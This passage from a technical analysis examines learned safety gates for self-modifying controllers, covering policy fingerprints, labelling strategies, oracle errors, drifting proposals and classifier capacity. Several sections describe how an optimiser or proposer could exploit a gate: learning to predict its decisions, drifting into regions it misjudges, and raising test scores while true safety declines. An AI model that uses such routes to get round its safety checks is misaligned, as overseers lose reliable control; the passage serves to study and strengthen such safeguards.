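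If the oracle drew new starting positions at every call, a controller that crashes from one position in a hundred would sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and p(θ) would lie between 0 and 1 even on raw weights. The builder can avoid this by fixing the scenarios, or by defining "safe" as a probability of failure below some limit. That definition makes the true label deterministic, although a label estimated from a few runs may still be wrong.

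Scrivens nevertheless calls overlap "structurally unavoidable". The claim matters because the theorem that limits classifiers assumes a form of overlap called absolute continuity: if unsafe proposals have zero probability of falling in a region of feature space, safe proposals must too. This condition fails when the features are raw weights and the oracle is deterministic, because safe proposals then always fall in the set of safe controllers and unsafe proposals never do.

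Even if the two classes were perfectly separable, a gate could still be useful, because it might approximate the oracle using fewer resources. Part of Scrivens's case is that perfect separability would make a gate unnecessary, since a zero-error rule would then exist. But the oracle is already a zero-error rule, and Scrivens assumes that it takes a lot of resources to run.

The geometric part of the case relies on transversality, which means that two surfaces cut across each other rather than touching or running side by side. A feature map that turns 240 weights into 13 numbers assigns the same 13 numbers to a whole surface of controllers. If the boundary between safe and unsafe controllers cuts through that surface, the surface contains both kinds. Scrivens concludes that every neighbourhood in feature space contains both safe and unsafe controllers, as long as random changes can reach every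 θ and the safety boundary is smooth. The paper refers to an appendix for the full argument, but that appendix covers only other results.

The conclusion is plausible for the 13 summaries. Controllers with the same summaries form a surface of at least 227 dimensions, and the safety boundary would need a very particular position to avoid crossing it. The argument fails for raw weights, because each "surface" is then a single controller, which the boundary cannot divide into safe and unsafe parts.

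Features can compress a controller without making safe and unsafe controllers overlap. For example, the action at x = 1 reduces two weights to one number, and controllers with the same action lie on a curve where w₁w₂ is constant. The safety boundary consists of two of these curves, w₁w₂ = 0.2 and w₁w₂ = 2.2, so it crosses none of the others. Features are good when the safety boundary at least roughly follows the curves of controllers that share the same feature values.

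Scrivens also argues that the Rényi divergence between the two classes, a measure of how different their distributions are, is finite when the boundary is piecewise smooth and the changes are normally distributed. The theorem requires this divergence to be finite, but on raw weights it is infinite because no controller belongs to both classes. Scrivens accepts elsewhere that the theorem does not cover perfectly separable classes, but describes them as a case in which the safety boundary misses the proposals altogether. The two-weight example contradicts this, because its boundary runs through the middle of the proposals and the raw weights still separate the classes perfectly.

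The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Scrivens's own ball verifier. Suppose a controller has been shown to keep a distance m from every obstacle, and L is an upper limit on how far the path can shift per unit of change in the weights. Then every controller whose weights are within m/L of that controller's is also safe. For the point-mass task, Scrivens reports m = 0.326 and an estimated L of 44.57, which gives a radius of about 0.0073. All 200 random controllers drawn from that ball were safe. If L is correct, the ball contains no unsafe controllers, so a gate that accepts only controllers inside it has a δ of zero and a TPR above zero, which would be impossible if absolute continuity held.

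The ball shows that the theorem's central assumption fails on raw weights, but not that anyone can learn a useful gate. With σ = 0.01, a typical proposal lies about 0.15 from its starting controller, roughly twenty times the ball's radius, so the ball would accept almost no proposals. Scrivens formally defines a classification gate as one that uses a low-dimensional feature map. The overlap claim is much more credible within that definition, but it does not support the paper's broader conclusion that no architecture and no amount of data could help.

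### Actions at learned probe states

Policy fingerprinting describes a controller (usually called a "policy" in reinforcement learning) by its actions at a fixed set of inputs, called probe states. The method feeds each probe state to the controller and joins the resulting actions into one list of numbers, the fingerprint. A second network, the evaluator, predicts the controller's total reward from that list.

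*Policy Evaluation Networks* learns the probe states along with the evaluator, starting from random noise. For each training controller, the method compares the predicted reward with the measured one and traces the error back through the evaluator and the controller to the probe states. It then adjusts the evaluator and the probe states to reduce the error, but not the controller's weights. This requires the controller's output to change smoothly with its input, as a neural network's generally does.

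A fingerprint solves the problem of equivalent networks, because two networks that always act alike also act alike at the probe states. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues note that it does not depend on the network's architecture. Its length depends only on the number of probe states and action components. Griesbach and D'Eramo chose it for this reason to describe compactly a network that estimates the value of actions, in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024).

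*Policy Evaluation Networks* compared fingerprints with raw weights on Cart Pole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The training data came from 1,000 randomly initialised controllers, each run for 100 episodes. Controllers that averaged more than 30 out of a possible 100 points were removed. The experiment then tested whether the evaluator could guide the improvement of new controllers, starting from five random ones and repeatedly adjusting their weights to raise the predicted reward.

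For linear controllers, raw weights and fingerprints both led to rewards of about 70. This is expected because a linear controller's action at a probe state is a weighted sum of its weights, which the evaluator's first layer could compute itself. For controllers with a hidden layer of 30 units, raw weights did not work, but fingerprints from 20 probe states (40 numbers in all) led to nearly the maximum reward from every starting point.

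The Cart Pole experiment began with 1,000 controllers of roughly 200 weights each, so its scale was close to that of Scrivens's point-mass experiment. The comparison suggests that recorded actions are worth trying before anyone concludes that classifiers cannot do the job. It is only suggestive because the Cart Pole controllers were independent random networks, and equivalent versions are a much greater problem for such networks than for small changes to one controller.

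*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to controllers with about 70,000 weights. It used 200 probe states, so the fingerprint for Swimmer, which has two action components, is 400 numbers long. An evaluator trained on neural-network controllers for Swimmer could also guide the design of a linear controller, a type it had never seen. The linear controller reached a reward of 345, compared with 360 for the best network in training. The researchers consider an encoder that processes each layer's weight matrix separately to be almost the same as using the raw weights.

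For their best-known result, they took three of the learned probe states for Swimmer, recorded what a near-optimal controller did in them, and trained a new network to reproduce just those three actions. The new network earned a reward of 355, compared with 364 for the original. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, five states were enough to reach a reward of about 2,200. These results show that a few examples can be enough to copy one good controller, but not that three or five states are enough to judge an arbitrary controller, which is what a gate has to do.

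The number of probe states needed for evaluation varied by task. With only five probe states, the method still found controllers that scored 314 on Swimmer and 2,790 on Hopper. On Walker, a two-legged robot, it needed at least 50 to reach a score above 2,000. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues recommend 200 as a reasonable compromise between keeping learning stable and limiting computation, and note that different controllers may need different probe states.

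For a recurrent controller, each probe would have to be a short sequence of observations, with the actions recorded along the way. The action of the point-mass controller depends on the internal activity of its 12 units as well as on the current observation. If that activity starts at zero, the equations Scrivens gives for the network produce an action of zero whatever the weights are. After one simulated step, the action reflects the input weights, biases and output weights, but not yet the recurrent weights or time constants.

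### From predicting reward to predicting failure

None of these evaluators predicts safety. They predict reward, and that makes their success less relevant to a gate than it first appears.

A single failure can make a controller unsafe but barely change its reward, which is summed over each run and averaged over many runs. Suppose an oracle tests a controller in 100 scenarios and the controller collides in one. Even if it loses all the reward for that scenario, its average reward falls by only about 1%, but its label changes from safe to unsafe. In its Cart Pole experiments, *Policy Evaluation Networks* divided the range of observed rewards into 41 equal intervals and trained the evaluator to predict the right one. Each interval covered about 2.4% of the range, so a 1% difference would often leave a controller in the same interval.

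The learned probe states have the same bias. Training moves them to inputs where differences in the controllers' actions explain differences in reward, and actions in a rare dangerous situation explain very little of the variation in reward. The prediction task strongly shapes the probes. When Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues used the method to predict the error of networks that recognise handwritten digits, the probe images started as noise and came to look like digits. Similarly, probes trained to predict average reward are more likely to resemble typical situations than the unusual ones in which a robot crashes.

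In some tasks, such as Cart Pole, reward does measure failure, because a controller earns it for as long as the pole stays up. The result for controllers with 30 hidden units therefore carries over to safety better than the results for Swimmer, where reward measures forward movement.

These papers also measured success in a way that tolerated wrong predictions. *Policy Evaluation Networks* ran each improved controller in the simulator and kept the one with the best measured reward, so a wrong prediction could waste computation but could not put a bad controller into use. A gate has no such check after it accepts a proposal. None of the three fingerprinting papers by Faccio's group and its predecessors reports a false acceptance rate.

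A builder can adapt the method by training the evaluator and the probe states on safety from the start. The target could be the yes-or-no label, but the smallest distance to any obstacle during the oracle's runs would be more informative. That distance distinguishes a near miss from a wide one, and a simulator can record it without extra runs. The probe states could also start from situations just before collisions, which the failed oracle runs already contain. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues similarly propose taking probe states from the agent's own experience.

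Safe and unsafe controllers can still overlap in their fingerprints, because the probe states do not cover every situation. For a network with 240 weights and two outputs, 20 probe states provide 40 numbers, which leaves about 200 independent ways to change the weights slightly without affecting the fingerprint. Some of these changes have no effect on behaviour, but others affect it only in situations that the probes do not cover. A practical check is to look for pairs of labelled controllers with nearly the same fingerprint but opposite labels. If there are such pairs, adding a probe state from the point where their simulated runs separate should help to tell them apart.

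### Short simulated runs

Unlike isolated actions, a short run shows how the controller and its surroundings affect each other over time. For example, small steering errors can build up until a robot is badly off course, even though each action looks reasonable by itself. The classifier can take the recorded positions and speeds as inputs, or a few numbers such as the closest approach to an obstacle.

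A short run misses later failures. In the point-mass task, the robot moves in a square 20 units wide, and the oracle's run lasts 200 steps of 0.02 seconds. With Scrivens's values for mass, force and damping, and assuming that drag is proportional to speed, a robot that starts from rest at full force covers about 7 units in the first 100 steps and about 23 in 200. The oracle's run can therefore reveal a collision with an obstacle 10 units away that a 100-step run would miss.

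Scrivens tested three gates that judged each proposal from partial runs, using fixed rules borrowed from safe reinforcement learning instead of a trained classifier. One gate used five runs of 100 steps, a sixth as much simulation as the standard oracle, which uses 15 runs of 200 steps. The totals over 200 proposals were as follows.

| Gate | False acceptances | True acceptances | Unsafe share of the total |
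|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| Lyapunov function | 34 | 108 | 24% |
| Safety shield | 54 | 146 | 27% |

The meaning of these figures depends on whether the totals are counts or sums of rates. If they are counts, the shield accepted all 200 proposals, so 27% of the proposals were unsafe, and the other two gates barely improved on that, assuming they received a similar mix. If they are sums of rates, all three gates accepted safe controllers about three times as often as unsafe ones, which is much better than the trained classifiers did from weights. The shield's total of exactly 200 makes counts the more natural reading for this table. With full access to the oracle, the shield and the gate based on constrained policy optimisation accepted no unsafe controllers, so the partial runs explain why those two accepted unsafe ones here.

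Where a run starts can matter more than how long it lasts. A run of 20 steps that begins close to an obstacle and at high speed may reveal a fault that 100 steps from an ordinary starting position would miss. But a controller may do badly in a situation it would never get into by itself. If the classifier gives such runs too much weight, the gate will reject safe controllers and its TPR will fall.

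## Choosing which controllers to label, and what happens when proposals change

After settling on features, a builder chooses which controllers to label with the oracle. This choice determines where the classifier has training data and where it has to extrapolate. The labelled controllers may be random changes to one controller, controllers near the safety boundary, or versions left over from an earlier training run, and each source leads to different mistakes on new proposals. Once the gate is in use, the training data also tends to match the proposals less well, because each acceptance can change what is proposed next.

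### Random changes to one parent

Randomly changing a controller already in service is an easy way to produce examples. If real proposals arise the same way, the error on held-out examples is a fair estimate of the error in use.

Such a sample can easily miss the boundary. In the two-weight system, the nearest unsafe controller to (1, 1) is 0.68 away. Random changes with σ = 0.1 almost never reach that far, so a thousand labels would very probably all be "safe". By contrast, most small changes to Scrivens's point-mass controller made it unsafe. A builder can label a small batch first and adjust σ until both labels appear, but the training set then no longer matches proposals made with the original σ.

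Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021), in *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, give a bound on what such a mismatch can cost. They classify states, but the argument works for controllers too:

error on proposals ≤ error on the sampled distribution + D + label mismatch

The first term is the error on new controllers sampled in the same way as the training set. Two classifiers of the type in use may disagree at one rate on sampled controllers and at another on real proposals. D is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. The label mismatch is how often the labelling oracle disagrees with the true standard. The proof assumes that the classifier type can represent the true boundary, so the bound does not cover classifiers that are too simple to do so.

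The bound also limits only the total error, which can be low even if δ is high.

Zhou and colleagues tested several sampling methods on a simulated three-link pendulum. A supervisor let a learning controller run until a classifier predicted danger, then switched to a corrective controller. Each classifier trained on 1,000 labelled states. The results below are for a pendulum with two links 10% heavier than in the model used for labelling.

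| Source of the training states | Successful corrections |
|---|---|
| States near those the pendulum visits | 80.8% |
| Half near visited states, half spread evenly | 91.0% |
| Spread evenly over all states | 99.7% |

Even sampling includes fewer safe states, so the classifier predicted danger sooner, which made correction easier. It also restricted the learning controller so much that its final performance was worse. The success rates therefore reflect caution more than accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues expect even sampling to give the higher total error. Raising a gate's acceptance threshold can provide similar caution while keeping the training sample representative.

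### Sampling near the safety boundary

Labelling a controller far inside the safe region adds little information, because the classifier could already predict that label. Labels near the boundary are more useful, and a builder can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a safe controller and an unsafe one. In the two-weight system, (1, 1) is safe and (0, 0) is unsafe. The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is safe, so the boundary lies between it and (0, 0). Five such oracle calls narrow the crossing point to between 0.438 and 0.469 in each weight. The exact value is 0.447.

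Active sampling is a more general version that uses the current classifier to help choose the next controllers to label. Xiao and colleagues improved their feasibility classifier, described earlier, through a related procedure they call feedback training. They sampled new states around a circular obstacle with the first classifier's boundary as a constraint, trained a replacement, and repeated the process.

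| Round | Training states | Test accuracy | Infeasible share while sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 84.9% | 6.65% |
| 2 | 800 | 91.5% | 5.28% |
| 3 | 600 | 96.0% | 0.58% |

With the last classifier, the control problem had no solution in only 0.04% of 25,000 further tests. An obstacle made of two overlapping discs was harder, with accuracy rising from 82.8% to 92.5%, but the last classifier again left only 0.04% of tests without a solution.

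The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because each round had its own test sample and the last contained only 200 states. The fall in the infeasible share is better supported. That fall also slowed further training, because at a share of 0.04% it takes about 250,000 attempts to find 100 infeasible states. The classifier had only four inputs, so a gate that takes hundreds of raw weights as input could need far more labels to learn its boundary.

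Boundary sampling has two drawbacks for a gate. It refines a boundary that the builder has already found, so a search between (1, 1) and (0, 0) does not reveal the second safe band, where both weights are negative. The sample also contains far more borderline cases than real proposals do. The classifier's error rate on the sample is therefore a poor estimate of δ or TPR in use, and the builder needs a separate test set drawn from real proposals.

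### Learning from weaker controllers

A well-trained controller may fail so rarely that random testing yields almost no unsafe examples. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for 300,000 episodes, as many as its training took, would produce about three falls.

They used failures from earlier in training, when the controller was weaker. Each training episode supplied a starting condition x, a description θ of the controller at that time, and whether it failed. In the simplest version, θ was the training iteration. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from x and θ. To test the final controller, they drew a batch of starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the controller failed.

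| Typical cost of finding one failure | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |

Across five controllers, the median reduction in the number of episodes needed to find a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. A simpler method reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It needed about 10,000 episodes on the humanoid and sometimes found no failures, because a controller can learn to handle those cases and still fail in others.

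The predictor also made it faster to estimate how often a controller fails. The method tests dangerous starting conditions more often than they occur, then gives those results less weight to correct for this. It took 15,000 humanoid episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 under random testing.

This assumes that weak and strong controllers fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability of g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is how prone controller θ is to failure. Weak controllers provide plenty of data about g. h remains uncertain for a strong controller, but a search for failures doesn't need it, because h doesn't affect which starting condition is most dangerous.

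A gate must decide whether a particular controller is safe, so it needs h, and the savings don't carry over to it directly. The method is better suited to improving the oracle, where it can pick the starting positions most likely to expose a bad proposal.

Old controllers can also serve as training examples for the gate, and they supply many unsafe ones. But an early version may crash at once, while a late one may fail only in unusual conditions. A classifier can therefore score well on a random held-out sample by learning to separate early versions from late ones, yet miss the late versions' failures, which are the ones that matter. Training on early versions and testing on later ones would reveal this problem.

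### When the oracle runs only a few simulations

The labels may be wrong. If a controller collides from a fraction f of starting positions and the oracle tests n positions at random, it wrongly labels the controller safe with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Starting positions that lead to a collision | Passes 15 runs | Passes 100 runs | Passes 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 86% | 37% | 5% |
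| 5% | 46% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

Scrivens used 15 runs per label on the point-mass task. If "safe" means never colliding from any starting position, these runs can mislabel an unsafe controller as safe but not the reverse, because a single collision proves that a controller is unsafe. A record without collisions is only weak evidence of safety. Uesato and colleagues found the same problem when they compared 50 humanoid controllers. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the controllers had never failed, so the test could not rank those 36.

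The gate learns these errors. If 100 controllers each collide from 5% of positions, an oracle that tests each one with 15 random runs would label about 46 of them safe. A gate that reproduced those labels perfectly would accept all 46, and its measured δ would be zero if it were tested on the same labels.

Fixed starting positions make the labels repeatable, but they don't reveal more failures. If no run starts near a certain narrow gap, every controller that fails only there gets the label "safe", and the classifier learns this consistent error as a rule. A test set labelled from the same positions misses the same failures, so at least the test labels should come from new positions and longer runs.

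The oracle can also save runs by stopping at the first collision, which leaves more simulation time for controllers that keep passing. Controllers near the boundary need that time most, because they fail in the fewest situations.

### When an accepted controller becomes the parent

In a system that improves step by step, each accepted controller becomes the starting point for the next round of changes, so the proposals move away from the controllers the gate was trained on.

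With 240 parameters and σ = 0.01, one change has a length of about 0.15. If successive accepted changes point in unrelated directions, the distance from the original parent grows with the square root of their number. After 100 acceptances, new proposals are about 1.6 from the original parent, ten times as far as the training examples.

A gate for the two-weight system can fail this way. Suppose all the training controllers have both weights between 0 and 1.2, and the gate accepts a controller if w₁ + w₂ is above 1.37. Within that range the gate accepts no unsafe controllers and about 63% of the safe ones. But no training controller has a product above 1.44, so the gate can't learn the upper safety limit of 2.2 from the training data. If the parent moves in small steps from (1, 1) to (1.4, 1.4), the next proposal might be (1.6, 1.6), which the gate accepts even though its product of 2.56 is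 unsafe. No other threshold on the same sum would help, since one high enough to reject (1.6, 1.6) would also reject (1, 1).

In the main theorems, Scrivens assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay fixed, which is doubtful for a system that keeps replacing its own controller. An extension allows the distributions to change if the divergence between the two classes stays bounded. For risk budgets that shrink as 1/nᵖ, the extension also requires p > α, where α is the order of the Rényi divergence, instead of just p > 1. The ceiling for a finite number of steps does not depend on the distributions staying fixed.

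When the parent changes, the ball verifier needs a new ball centred on the new parent. Scrivens's procedure first checks that the new parent is safe, then measures its margin and recalculates the radius. A learned gate could likewise use a newly labelled batch of controllers around each new parent, but labelling the batch takes many more oracle calls than checking the parent alone.

### Detecting unfamiliar proposals

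Recent work on latent safety filters deals with the same problem for states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a failure classifier on the compressed state of a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. It then uses the model's predictions to work out which states lead to failure. As the earlier simulated-car example showed, such a filter can rate an unfamiliar danger as safe because the model predicts a safe outcome.

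Seo and colleagues respond by treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree, after removing the part due to ordinary randomness. They set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a value that a stated share of familiar cases will stay below. They tested the filter in simulation and on a robot arm, including in a game of Jenga, and report that it steered away from known and unseen failures.

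The formal guarantee is narrower than this result. It limits how often the filter flags a familiar case by mistake, but does not ensure that an unfamiliar case will exceed the threshold. Suppose a builder added more gates to the one above, and they also used only the sum of the weights. They would all classify (1.6, 1.6) as safe, so the distance to the nearest labelled controller would be a better warning than comparing their outputs. In the humanoid experiment, Uesato and colleagues used a classifier that predicted a higher chance of failure for cases far from its training data.

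The distance must also use features that distinguish new kinds of controller from familiar ones. Seo and colleagues warn that a world model often maps an unfamiliar input to a familiar-looking latent, so they measure uncertainty on the transition rather than on the predicted latent alone. Summary statistics can similarly make a new kind of controller look familiar.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how conservative the filter is while the robot runs. It compares each predicted latent with the one inferred from the next observation, uses the recent errors to build a set of plausible latents, and judges safety by the worst member of that set. A filter gets this feedback at every step, but a gate gets it only when someone runs the oracle or the controller itself, so the gate may accept several bad proposals before its error estimate adjusts.

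### Searching for proposals that the gate accepts

Proposals can also drift because an optimiser selects them. A gate with a δ of 0.2% and a TPR of 19%, as in the best synthetic case described earlier, would accept about 361 safe controllers and 16 unsafe ones from 10,000 random proposals of which 81% are unsafe. If controllers gain speed by cutting close to obstacles, an optimiser that keeps the fastest accepted controller favours the gate's mistakes and may well choose one of the 16, even though the gate's δ has not changed.

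An optimiser that has access to the gate's score is more dangerous. In the two-weight example, the score w₁ + w₂ rises fastest along the diagonal. A search that starts at (1, 1) and moves in that direction leaves the safe region when both weights pass 1.48. The score keeps rising after that, so the gate accepts every proposal on the path, although its δ on the training distribution was zero.

Hiding the score slows the search but does not correct the classifier's mistakes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its accept and reject decisions, or from leaked transcripts. A builder can limit the number of queries and measure δ on proposals from the actual optimiser instead of on random ones.

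Adding the discovered mistakes to the training set may not be enough. Scrivens's barrier-function gate received adversarial samples during its run and averaged a δ of 9% and a TPR of 5% over 500 steps. A fixed gate trained on 200 examples averaged a δ of 37% and a TPR of 42%. The adversarial gate was much stricter, but it accepted a larger share of unsafe controllers than of safe ones. The comparison is weak evidence against adversarial retraining in general, because it comes from a single run and the two gates differed in other ways.

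### Retraining on accepted controllers only

A gate in use produces new labels, but often only for the controllers it accepts, because nobody runs the others. The invented gate from the beginning accepted 940 safe and 30 unsafe controllers, and rejected 10 safe and 20 unsafe ones. If only the 970 accepted controllers are labelled, the builder can see that about 3% are unsafe but cannot calculate δ. The 30 rejected controllers might all be unsafe or all be safe, so δ could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

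Retraining on those 970 labels alone can make the gate worse. The new classifier has no examples from the region that the old one rejected, and 97% of its examples are safe. It may predict "safe" in that region too and accept the 20 unsafe controllers that the old gate caught. If the builder instead marks every rejected controller as unsafe, the 10 safe ones get false labels. The next gate is then likely to be stricter, and after several rounds the gate could reject everything. Scrivens's retrained gate did reject everything, though the cause is unknown.

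Feedback training may have a mild form of this bias. A barrier constraint must hold at the start of a run, so Xiao and colleagues discard sampled states that violate it. If they also do this for the learned constraint, as they appear to, later rounds contain no states that the current classifier rejects, so those rounds can't correct its mistaken rejections.

The remedy is to send a random share of rejected proposals to the oracle. If the builder labels one in ten, each of those labels should count ten times in training and in the estimate of δ. In the invented example, that means labelling about 3 rejected controllers per batch, which is too few to use alone but adds up over many batches. Labelling them in a simulator creates no physical risk, but on real hardware it means deliberately running controllers that the gate has classified as unsafe, so the builder may have to rely on the original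 training labels for that region.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical regulators face a similar problem with drug trials. They may approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the latest one, small declines in effectiveness can add up to a large one, which the trial literature calls bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for updates to diagnostic software.

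An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them improved. In one scenario, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was acceptable on its own, but any two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The results below are averages over 50 simulations of 200 time steps.

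| Comparison required for approval | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| With the latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| With the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| With every approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing updates with the first version worked here because no later version surpassed it. In another simulation, updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The same policy kept approving updates that were worse than the current version, and both measures ended at 74.9%, compared with 79.9% under a stricter policy that required updates to match every approved version. The stricter policy approves good updates more slowly, however. When each proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under the stricter policy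 and 77.1% under the policy that compared updates only with the latest version.

A gate that compares each new controller with its parent can let safety decline gradually in the same way. If each controller may lose 5% of its parent's clearance from obstacles, 20 acceptances can reduce the clearance to 36% of the original. A fixed minimum clearance prevents this, as long as the gate measures clearance accurately.

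Feng and colleagues' error control is guaranteed only when the data come from the same distribution over the whole period. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing over time, their strict policy averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for making no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore addresses data whose distribution changes over time.

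### Better test scores with worse performance

Even a gate that always agrees with its oracle can approve a long decline. Moser and colleagues proved this with a simple construction in which nobody tries to deceive the gate. The construction has 2k tasks. A test counts how many of them a program solves within a time limit, while the true score counts every task the program eventually solves.

With k = 5, the first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After one update the scores are 1 and 9, and after five they are 5 and 5. The test score rises with each update, so a gate that measures it perfectly accepts all five updates while the true score falls by half.

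The construction proves that such a sequence can exist, but doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to produce one. It applies to controllers because their oracles also stop after a fixed time. Scrivens's point-mass runs last 4 seconds, so a controller that hits an obstacle after 3.9 seconds fails, but one that moves slightly more slowly and hits it after 4.1 seconds passes. Repeated selection for passing the test could favour controllers that delay their collisions. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the test's results.

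Moser and colleagues recommend using the short test for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger budget. In the example, a longer time limit would reveal the slow solutions and therefore the loss. It is an open question how quickly performance can decline when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

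## Choosing the classifier's capacity and reading its training accuracy

After choosing the features and labelling the controllers, the builder has to choose the classifier's capacity, which is the range of labellings it can fit. A classifier with too little capacity cannot represent the boundary between safe and unsafe controllers, while one with too much can fit every training label without learning where the boundary is. Training accuracy is therefore hard to interpret until the builder knows how accurately the same classifier could fit random labels.

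### Too little capacity

In the two-weight system, a straight-line gate that accepts the safe controllers (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must also accept (0, 0), which is halfway between them. But (0, 0) is also halfway between the unsafe controllers (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a gate that rejects both of those must also reject (0, 0). No straight line can classify all four controllers correctly, however many labels the builder collects.

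A network with two hidden ReLU units can separate the two safe controllers from the two unsafe ones. One unit computes w₁ + w₂ and the other computes −(w₁ + w₂), and each outputs zero when its result is negative. Their outputs add up to the absolute value of w₁ + w₂, which is 2 for the safe controllers and 0 for the unsafe ones.

A gate that gets four points right can still be a poor gate. The table shows how some gates with hand-set thresholds would perform if the proposals' weights were spread evenly between −2 and 2.

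| Gate | Accuracy | TPR | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight line: w₁ + w₂ above 1.5 | 75% | 42% | 8% |
| Two hidden units: size of w₁ + w₂ above 1.5 | 83% | 83% | 16% |
| Four hidden units: size of w₁ + w₂ between 1.5 and 3 | 89% | 82% | 7% |

The line misses the whole band of safe controllers with negative weights. Two hidden units cover both bands but double δ, because the gate also accepts the unsafe controllers around the second band. Two more units add an upper limit and exclude most of the controllers that overcorrect. The true boundary is curved, so a network needs even more units to follow it closely.

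### Counting the labellings a linear classifier can fit

Four points have 16 possible labellings. A straight line can produce 14 of them, all except the one above and its reverse. Thomas Cover proved a general formula in 1965. If a linear classifier has m adjustable coefficients, including its threshold, then the number of labellings of n points that it can fit exactly is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−1)]

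where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The points must be in general position, which for a line in the plane means that no three of them lie on one line. Randomly changed weights meet this condition with probability one. For the four controllers, n is 4 and m is 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ, the total number of labellings, gives the share that the classifier can fit. This share equals the probability of getting at most m − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses.

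A linear classifier on the 240 raw weights of the point-mass controller has 241 coefficients. With 300 labelled controllers, the share of possible labellings it can fit equals the chance of at most 240 heads in 299 fair coin tosses, so it fails on fewer than one labelling in a trillion trillion. With 1,000 controllers, the share is the chance of at most 240 heads in 999 tosses, which is about one in 10⁶³. The share falls from nearly all labellings to almost none around 482 controllers, where it is exactly half.

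If a linear gate on raw weights perfectly separated 300 labelled controllers, that would be no evidence that it had learned anything, but if it separated 1,000, the labels would almost certainly follow a pattern that a flat boundary can describe.

The formula also helps to identify the inputs in the 300-label runs that Scrivens reports, where logistic regression reached a training accuracy of only 61.0%. With the 240 raw weights as inputs, it could have fitted nearly all 300 labels, and about 80% even with a strong penalty on large coefficients. The low accuracy supports the earlier inference that these runs used the 13 summary statistics.

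### Training accuracy on random labels

A linear classifier that cannot fit 1,000 random labels exactly can still fit well over half of them. The expected share of labels it fits is easiest to derive for least squares, which chooses coefficients that bring the scores as close as possible to +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe.

The score that least squares gives to a training controller is a weighted sum of all the labels, including the controller's own. The weight on its own label is called its leverage, h. The leverages of all the training controllers add up to the number of coefficients, so the average is 241/1,000, or 0.241. If the labels are coin flips, the other labels add a random amount with mean zero and variance h(1 − h). The score has the right sign when this random amount does not outweigh the controller's own label. Treating the random amount as normally distributed gives

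expected training accuracy ≈ Φ(√(h / (1 − h)))

where Φ is the normal probability function from the synthetic test. With h = 0.241 this is Φ(0.563), or about 71%. Scrivens reports 71.8% for logistic regression on the same number of inputs and labels. The 71% is an original approximation and not a figure from Scrivens. Logistic regression also minimises a slightly different error from least squares, so the two need not agree exactly.

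A five-nearest-neighbour classifier also has a baseline training accuracy. When scikit-learn, the library Scrivens lists, scores the classifier on its own training set, it counts each controller as one of its own five neighbours. The vote is then right if at least two of the other four share the controller's label, which has a probability of 11/16, or 69%, with random labels.

| Classifier and inputs | Labels | Expected on random labels | Reported by Scrivens |
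|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 13 summaries | 300 | 59% | 61.0% |
| Logistic regression, 13 summaries | 1,000 | 55% | 56.6% |
| Logistic regression, 240 raw weights | 1,000 | 71% | 71.8% |
| Logistic regression, all 253 inputs | 1,000 | 72% | 71.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, 13 summaries | 300 | 69% | 72.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, 13 summaries | 1,000 | 69% | 69.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, 240 raw weights | 1,000 | 69% | 69.2% |
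| Nearest neighbours, all 253 inputs | 1,000 | 69% | 68.6% |

Chance would move these figures by about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 labels and nearly 3 with 300, so every reported value is close to what coin flips would produce. These classifiers apparently found almost no pattern in the labels. The linear support vector machine scored somewhat higher on raw weights (75.6%), but the error it minimises is closer to the number of mistakes, so it may also score higher on random labels.

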